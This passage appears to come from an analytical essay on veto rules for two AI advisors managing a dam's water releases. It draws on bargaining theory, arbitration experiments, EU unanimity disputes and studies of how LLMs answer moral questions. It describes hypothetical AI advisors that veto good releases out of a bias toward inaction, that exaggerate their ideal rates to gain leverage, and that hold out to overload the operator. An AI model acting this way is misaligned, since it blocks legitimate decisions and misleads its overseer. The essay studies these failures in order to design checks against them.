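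These results concern moral choices in which values conflict but a single model gives the advice. The models tested were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old, so current models may behave differently. In Park's food-factory scenario, both commercial models recommended halting production, which shows that the cautious choice can be an active one.

The format of a question can make a language model appear to have a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) found in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* that AI agents typically react much more strongly than people to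 the way a choice is presented. Leading reasoning models were less susceptible but not immune, and they cost substantially more.

An operator can check for both biases by varying the question. If the form asks "Do you approve this release?", a habit of answering "no" and omission bias both lead to a veto. If it asks "Do you object to this release?", the habit of answering "no" leads to approval, while omission bias still favours a veto. The operator should also reverse the starting point by asking whether to close gates that are already open. If an advisor resists both opening closed gates and closing open ones, given the same forecast and stakes, it is favouring the status quo rather than protecting the water supply.

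### How the tilt compounds

A unanimity rule already favours the default, and a bias toward inaction in each advisor adds to this effect. In the earlier example, two independent advisors each approve 80 percent of good releases and 30 percent of bad ones. Suppose this bias turns a quarter of each advisor's approvals into vetoes.

| Who decides | Good releases passed | Bad releases passed |
|---|---|---|
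| One advisor, no tilt | 80% | 30% |
| One advisor, with the tilt | 60% | 22.5% |
| Both must approve, no tilt | 64% | 9% |
| Both must approve, the tilt acts independently | 36% | 5% |
| Both must approve, the tilt acts on the same releases | 48% | 7% |

The tilt makes a single advisor reject a quarter of the good releases it would otherwise approve. If it affects the two advisors independently, the pair passes only 0.75², or 56 percent, of the good releases it would otherwise have passed. Together, the rule and the tilt stop 64 of every 100 good releases.

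The tilt also weakens the case for the second veto if it arises independently in each advisor. Requiring both approvals beats relying on one advisor only when the ratio of gains to losses is below a break-even point, which falls from 1.31 to 0.73 because each advisor already rejects more of the bad releases by itself. If the same wording or kind of risk triggers the tilt in both advisors, the break-even point stays at 1.31. Two copies of one model are more likely to share a tilt this way, but they are also more likely to share other mistakes.

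A readiness to give in has the opposite effect. Suppose the advisors have no tilt but discuss each release, and when they disagree, the one that objects gives in half the time. Half of the split cases then pass, so the pair approves 80 percent of good releases and 30 percent of bad ones, the same rates as one advisor alone. The second veto therefore doesn't change how often the system is right.

With both the tilt and this readiness to give in, the pair would pass 60 percent of good releases and 22.5 percent of bad ones, the same as a single tilted advisor. An operator couldn't tell from the overall approval rate whether the vetoes were working, and might assume they were working moderately well. To check, the operator would have to record each advisor's verdict before and after the discussion. The operator could then measure the tilt from the early verdicts and compare them with the later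 ones to see how often an objection survived.

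## Which changes to the rule reduce the bias toward inaction?

An operator who finds that two vetoes are stopping good releases can change the rule instead of the advisors. The changes below address different causes of inaction, and each involves a tradeoff.

| Change | What it fixes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A default chosen for the case | An advisor that likes the status quo has no reason to negotiate | A failed vote can leave both advisors worse off |
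| A deadline, then a human decision | Talks that never end | Part of each veto's protection, and the human's time |
| Approvals that expire | Emergency measures that outlast the emergency | Good policies can lapse |
| Vetoes limited to named harms | Vetoes of minor changes | Protection against harms that nobody listed |
| A duty to make a counterproposal | Acceptable options that nobody has proposed | A quick refusal |
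| Package proposals | Trades that separate votes would block | A separate check on each part |

### A coin flip as the default

Suppose again that the supply advisor's ideal release is 3, the flood advisor's is 8, and the current rate is 5, so no change can pass. The operator could announce that if the advisors don't agree, a coin flip will set the rate at 3 or 8.

If each advisor's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal, the flip gives each an even chance of losing 0 or 25, an average of 12.5. The supply advisor prefers a rate *r* to the flip if (*r* − 3)² is less than 12.5, which includes any rate from 3 up to about 6.54. The flood advisor likewise prefers any rate from about 4.46 up to 8. Both therefore prefer any rate between about 4.46 and 6.54 to the flip.

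The advisors have this room for agreement because squared losses make them averse to risk. A miss of 5 units is four times as bad as a miss of 2.5, so a certain miss of 2.5 is better than an even chance of 0 or 5. If losses were proportional to distance, only a rate of 5.5 would be as good as the coin flip for both advisors, and neither would gain by agreeing to it. If losses grew with the square root of distance, the supply advisor would accept nothing above 4.25 and the flood advisor nothing below 6.75, so they would leave the decision to the coin flip. Whether the coin flip encourages agreement therefore depends on the formula a designer uses to score the advisors.

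The coin flip may not change the rate, since 5 is still within the acceptable range, but the supply advisor can no longer insist on 5. A coin weighted three to one in favour of 8 would shift the range to 5.5 to 7.33, so the flood advisor would refuse to stay at 5. An operator might use such a coin when a storm is likely.

A coin-flip default is risky because the talks may fail and leave the decision to the coin. If both advisors' losses count equally, their combined loss is 25 after a flip, 13 at the current rate of 5, and 12.5 at the best rate, 5.5. Even if every successful negotiation ended at 5.5, the flip would be a better default than staying at 5 only if fewer than 4 percent of negotiations failed. If the dam were stuck at 4 instead, the combined loss there would be 17, and the flip would be better if fewer than 36 percent failed. A coin flip is therefore easier to justify when the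 status quo is clearly bad.

An advisor can also exploit the flip by exaggerating its ideal. If the flood advisor claims an ideal of 10, the supply advisor faces a flip between 3 and 10 and will accept anything up to 7.95 to avoid it. A flood advisor that makes the only offer can then get 7.95 instead of 6.54. The lie hurts the flood advisor only if the talks fail, when its expected loss is 14.5 instead of 12.5. If both advisors exaggerate as far as the scale allows, a failed vote either shuts the gates or opens them fully. The operator can prevent such exaggeration by fixing the two fallback rates in advance, or by estimating the advisors' ideals from their past choices.

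*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) describes voting rules with a similar fallback. In one, each voter names a proposed consensus and a fallback choice. If everyone proposes the same consensus, it wins. Otherwise, the fallback on a randomly drawn ballot wins. Two advisors could end up with 3 or 8 just because one proposed 5.2 and the other 5.8. Another version draws a voter at random and adopts that voter's proposed consensus if everyone prefers it to the fallback lottery. Each advisor would then propose the rate it likes best among those the other would accept, so the result would be close to 4.46 or 6.54.

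*Towards a New Democracy* objects that tossing a coin between two options encourages a minority to hold out, which prevents real consensus. Drawing one ballot at random reduces this problem in a large group, because a tenth of the voters have only a one-in-ten chance of getting their choice. It makes no difference with two advisors, because an advisor that refuses to settle still has a 50% chance of getting its proposal chosen, even if the proposal is poor.

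### How the fallback shapes the bargain

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the option with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what happens without an agreement. Theories that the person finds more credible get more weight. For two equally weighted advisors with squared losses, the formula predicts these results:

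| Default | Agreed release |
|---|---|
| Release of 1 | 3.6 |
| Stay at 5 | 5 |
| Coin flip between 3 and 8 | 5.5 |
| Release of 10 | 7.4 |

A release of 10 is 2 units from the flood advisor's ideal but 7 from the supply advisor's, so the supply advisor has to concede more.

In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point is what would happen if the parties failed to agree. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a disagreement point. They consider giving each theory its worst outcome, doing nothing, and following a theory picked at random, with odds matching its credibility. They find no uniquely compelling choice. A designer has the same difficulty because the default affects which advisor prevails, and no default is obviously neutral.

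In one of their examples, combining decisions into a package avoids coin flips. A person faces two decisions, and two equally credible theories each assign much higher stakes to a different one. If the person treats the decisions separately, the formula recommends a coin flip for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. By combining them, the person can follow each theory on the decision where it assigns higher stakes, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 under both.

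Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a weakness, because the result depends on how someone divides up the decisions, and nobody can put every decision into one package. They also point out that the formula does not favour safe options over gambles. If two theories each value a charity budget in proportion to their own cause's share, the formula gives a coin flip for the whole budget the same score as an even split. To stop the advisors from agreeing to gamble with a dam, a designer has to build risk aversion into their scores.

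The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively preferred the main alternative to bargaining, which is to average the theories' scores, weighting each theory by its credibility. The published version calls it an open question which approach is better. Averaging would remove the reservoir advisors' vetoes altogether, but it would require a common scale for flood damage and water shortages.

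### A deadline and a human decision

The operator can also set a deadline and decide alone if the advisors haven't agreed by then, which is a form of arbitration. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any outcome. If the parties expect the arbitrator to split the difference between their last positions, each has a reason to hold out for more, which researchers call the chilling effect. Final-offer arbitration is meant to prevent this. The arbitrator must choose one party's last offer unchanged, so an extreme offer will probably lose.

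Suppose the advisors believe that the operator's preferred rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 7, and that the operator will pick the offer nearer to that rate. With squared losses, the supply advisor's best offer is about 4.56 and the flood advisor's is about 6.44, much closer together than 3 and 8. Both would prefer any rate between 5.33 and 5.67 to arbitration, so they would agree to move the rate from 5. If talks fail, the average combined loss is 14.3, compared with 25 for the coin flip.

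Experiments have given mixed results on whether final-offer arbitration encourages people to settle. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates*, found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration. Disputes were rarer when they cost more, and when the award was harder to predict.

The arbitrator in that experiment was a computer that drew awards at random, so nobody could influence it by holding out. *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005) used human arbitrators. About 10 percent of negotiations failed without arbitration, a third failed with conventional arbitration, and slightly more than 10 percent failed with final-offer arbitration.

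The order of final offers and negotiation also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024) studied 204 people in disputes where only one side knew how strong its case was. When the parties negotiated first and submitted final offers only if they failed to settle, 56 percent of cases went to arbitration. When they exchanged final offers before negotiating, 37 percent did, which is not statistically different from the 41 percent under conventional arbitration. An operator who uses final offers should therefore collect them early and leave the advisors time to settle.

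Arbitrators also learn more from the offers when they must choose one of them. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, studied police and firefighter pay disputes in New Jersey, which changed its default from final-offer to conventional arbitration in 1996. They estimate that the change more than doubled the gap between the two sides' offers, and that offers had conveyed information more than twice as precisely under the final-offer rule. Even so, conventional awards came closer to the ideal wage under state law, because arbitrators could choose a figure between the offers. An operator who can judge a release independently may likewise do better when not limited to the advisors' final offers.

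Arbitration over American medical bills shows how a tie-breaker can become a routine way to decide. Under the No Surprises Act, insurers and out-of-network doctors or hospitals that can't agree on a payment can use final-offer arbitration. In *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than $22.4 Billion*, Hoadley and Watts report that officials expected about 22,000 disputes a year, but providers started 2.6 million in 2025. Providers won about 85 percent of disputes that year, so they had little reason to accept a lower payment. Hoadley and Watts estimate that even at that volume, only 6 percent of eligible claims go to arbitration.

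*The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (Hoadley, Watts and colleagues) reports that Virginia's arbitration system handled 252 cases in a year, while the federal system received more than 34,000 from Virginia. Providers won 45 percent of the state cases. An insurer that is suing over the federal process credits Virginia's explicit guardrails and guidance for the difference, though it has an interest in that explanation.

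AI advisors could overload an operator in the same way, because they lose nothing by refusing to settle unless the designer adds a penalty. They might also learn whom the operator tends to favour, which would give the favoured advisor less reason to compromise. *Learning from the Interest Arbitration Experience* (Olson and Rau, 1997) found that in Wisconsin teachers' pay negotiations, an award changed what both sides expected of the arbitrator and influenced their next settlement. But knowing the operator's views can help if the advisors are overconfident, since in experiments by the economist Dickinson, optimism about the arbitrator's views led to more extreme offers and more disputes.

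### Approvals that expire

In an earlier example, the advisors raised the release to 7 for a storm that missed, and the flood advisor then vetoed any cut. If the approval had expired after three days and the rate had automatically returned to 5, the supply advisor could have agreed to the emergency release without the risk that a veto would keep the rate at 7.

Expiry dates make it harder to keep policies that are meant to be permanent, because each renewal gives both advisors another chance to veto. Honest mistakes alone can end a good policy. If a pair of advisors approves a good policy 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes at each vote, a policy that needs renewal every six months has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting five years.

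While the EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets needed unanimous renewal every six months, any one member state could end it by vetoing renewal. Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025) argues that expiry dates alone "ensure veto continuity" and recommends specific conditions for ending or reviewing sanctions. It also notes that the EU has kept sanctions on Russia for more than a decade despite the expiry dates.

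In December 2025 the EU replaced the renewals with a ban on transferring the assets. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) provides for an annual review and for ending the ban once Russia has stopped its war, it has provided enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild, and its actions no longer pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. Hungary had no veto because the regulation relies on Article 122, an emergency provision that requires only a qualified majority, although IEP Bocconi counts this among the decisions that Hungary chose not to block. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the ban is foreign policy and that the EU exceeded its powers by treating it as an economic measure.

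At the reservoir, an emergency release could end automatically when the lake falls to a set level or the chance of a storm drops below 20 percent. Neither advisor could then prolong it or cut it short. The conditions need to be chosen carefully, because a fixed rule can also force a bad action, as Lake Mendocino's old manual could.

### Narrower vetoes

A designer could let the supply advisor veto only releases that would take the lake below the level the town needs for summer. The advisor could still argue against other releases without blocking them, much as a voter under majority rule with a veto can vote "no" without vetoing. This would stop the advisor from vetoing minor changes, provided that the harm is clearly defined and someone else checks whether a release would cause it.

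A vague definition can let one party block a decision, as in EU law. Even where foreign policy decisions need only a majority, a government can stop a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* describes this as effectively restoring the veto. A lake level leaves less room for interpretation than the word "vital", although the advisors could still argue about the forecast.

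Another option is to limit vetoes to irreversible actions, but at a dam, waiting can be irreversible too. The operator can close the gates after a release but can't get the water back, and keeping them shut before a storm can cause a flood that nobody can undo. If the rule covered only active steps, the supply advisor could veto a release, but the flood advisor could not veto keeping the gates shut. A designer should therefore define the veto by the harm it prevents, whether that harm comes from acting or from waiting.

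*EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* also proposes that governments agree unanimously on the broad aims of sanctions and settle the details by majority. The reservoir advisors could approve a range of rates for the season and let the operator choose within it. But with a rate of 5 already in force, the supply advisor might veto even a range of 4 to 7, because its expected loss would rise from 4 to 7 if the operator were equally likely to choose any rate in that range. The designer would have to set the range before the system starts or also change the default.

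A softer rule lets an objector abstain without blocking the decision, as EU governments can on foreign policy through constructive abstention. Kiorri, in *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, counts only two uses: by Cyprus on the Kosovo mission, and by Ireland, Austria and Malta in 2022 on lethal aid for Ukraine. An AI advisor could similarly abstain when a proposal barely affects its goal. A determined objector could still block action, and whenever one of two advisors abstained, the other would decide alone.

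The EU treaties also contain passerelle clauses, which let governments move some decisions from unanimity to majority voting without changing the treaties. Governments must agree unanimously to use a clause, and according to Kiorri, they have used none since the clauses took effect in 2009. After Orbán's defeat, Bruegel's *Europe beyond unanimity on security* (2026) urged governments to use the foreign policy clause before another obstructive government came to power. By August, Germany had blocked sanctions on Israeli politicians, and Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) was still calling for governments to use the clause.

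The EU has instead moved some decisions to policy areas where a majority is enough, for example by treating its phase-out of Russian fuel as trade policy. An operator who needs both advisors' consent to change the advisors' voting rule may be tempted to relabel decisions similarly. The operator would do better to keep the power to change the rule and write down in advance when they may use it.

### Counterproposals and packages

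A designer can require an advisor to name a release rate it would accept whenever it vetoes a proposal. This helps when an acceptable option exists but the proposer hasn't found it. In the earlier example, if the supply advisor's ideal rate was only 2.5, the flood advisor's offer of 5 failed and the rate stayed at 1. If the supply advisor had to counter with its own rate, it could propose 2.5, which the flood advisor also prefers to 1.

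Counterproposals don't help when the starting point is 5, because the supply advisor will name a lower rate and the flood advisor a higher one. A counterproposal may also be more a bargaining position than a serious offer. The New Jersey estimates suggest that people make more moderate offers when an arbitrator must choose one of the offers. An operator could get a similar effect by treating each advisor's last counterproposal as its final offer.

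Package proposals make trades possible, but they also let an advisor hold up a useful change to win something unrelated, as Hungary tried to do with the Ukraine loan. An operator can reduce this risk by allowing packages only for settings that affect each other, such as winter space and the refill date.

### When to keep the strict veto

Suppose the operator proposes to store more water than the dam has ever held. If the dam is sound, the town gains some extra water in summer. If it has a hidden weakness, it could fail and destroy the town. The town would lose little by waiting a year for an inspection.

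A strict veto suits this decision. A coin flip would give a dangerous proposal an even chance of approval, and a short deadline could force a decision before the inspection is finished. Limiting vetoes to named harms would also be risky, because the designer may not have listed the weakness that matters.

When delay does little harm, wrongful rejections are also less harmful, because the operator can submit a good proposal again. With the approval rates used earlier, two independent advisors both approve 64 percent of good proposals on the first vote. If their mistakes are also independent from one vote to the next, 87 percent of good proposals pass within two votes. But the share of bad proposals that pass rises from 9 percent after one vote to 17 percent after two and 38 percent after five. The operator should therefore hold another vote only when there is new evidence or the proposal has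 changed.

If the possible loss is large enough compared with the gain, even two approvals are too weak a safeguard, and the operator should leave the lake at its current level until an inspection gives better evidence. At the same dam, a strict veto could still apply to raising the lake. Storm releases, where waiting is more dangerous than acting, could instead have a deadline of a few hours, after which the operator decides.
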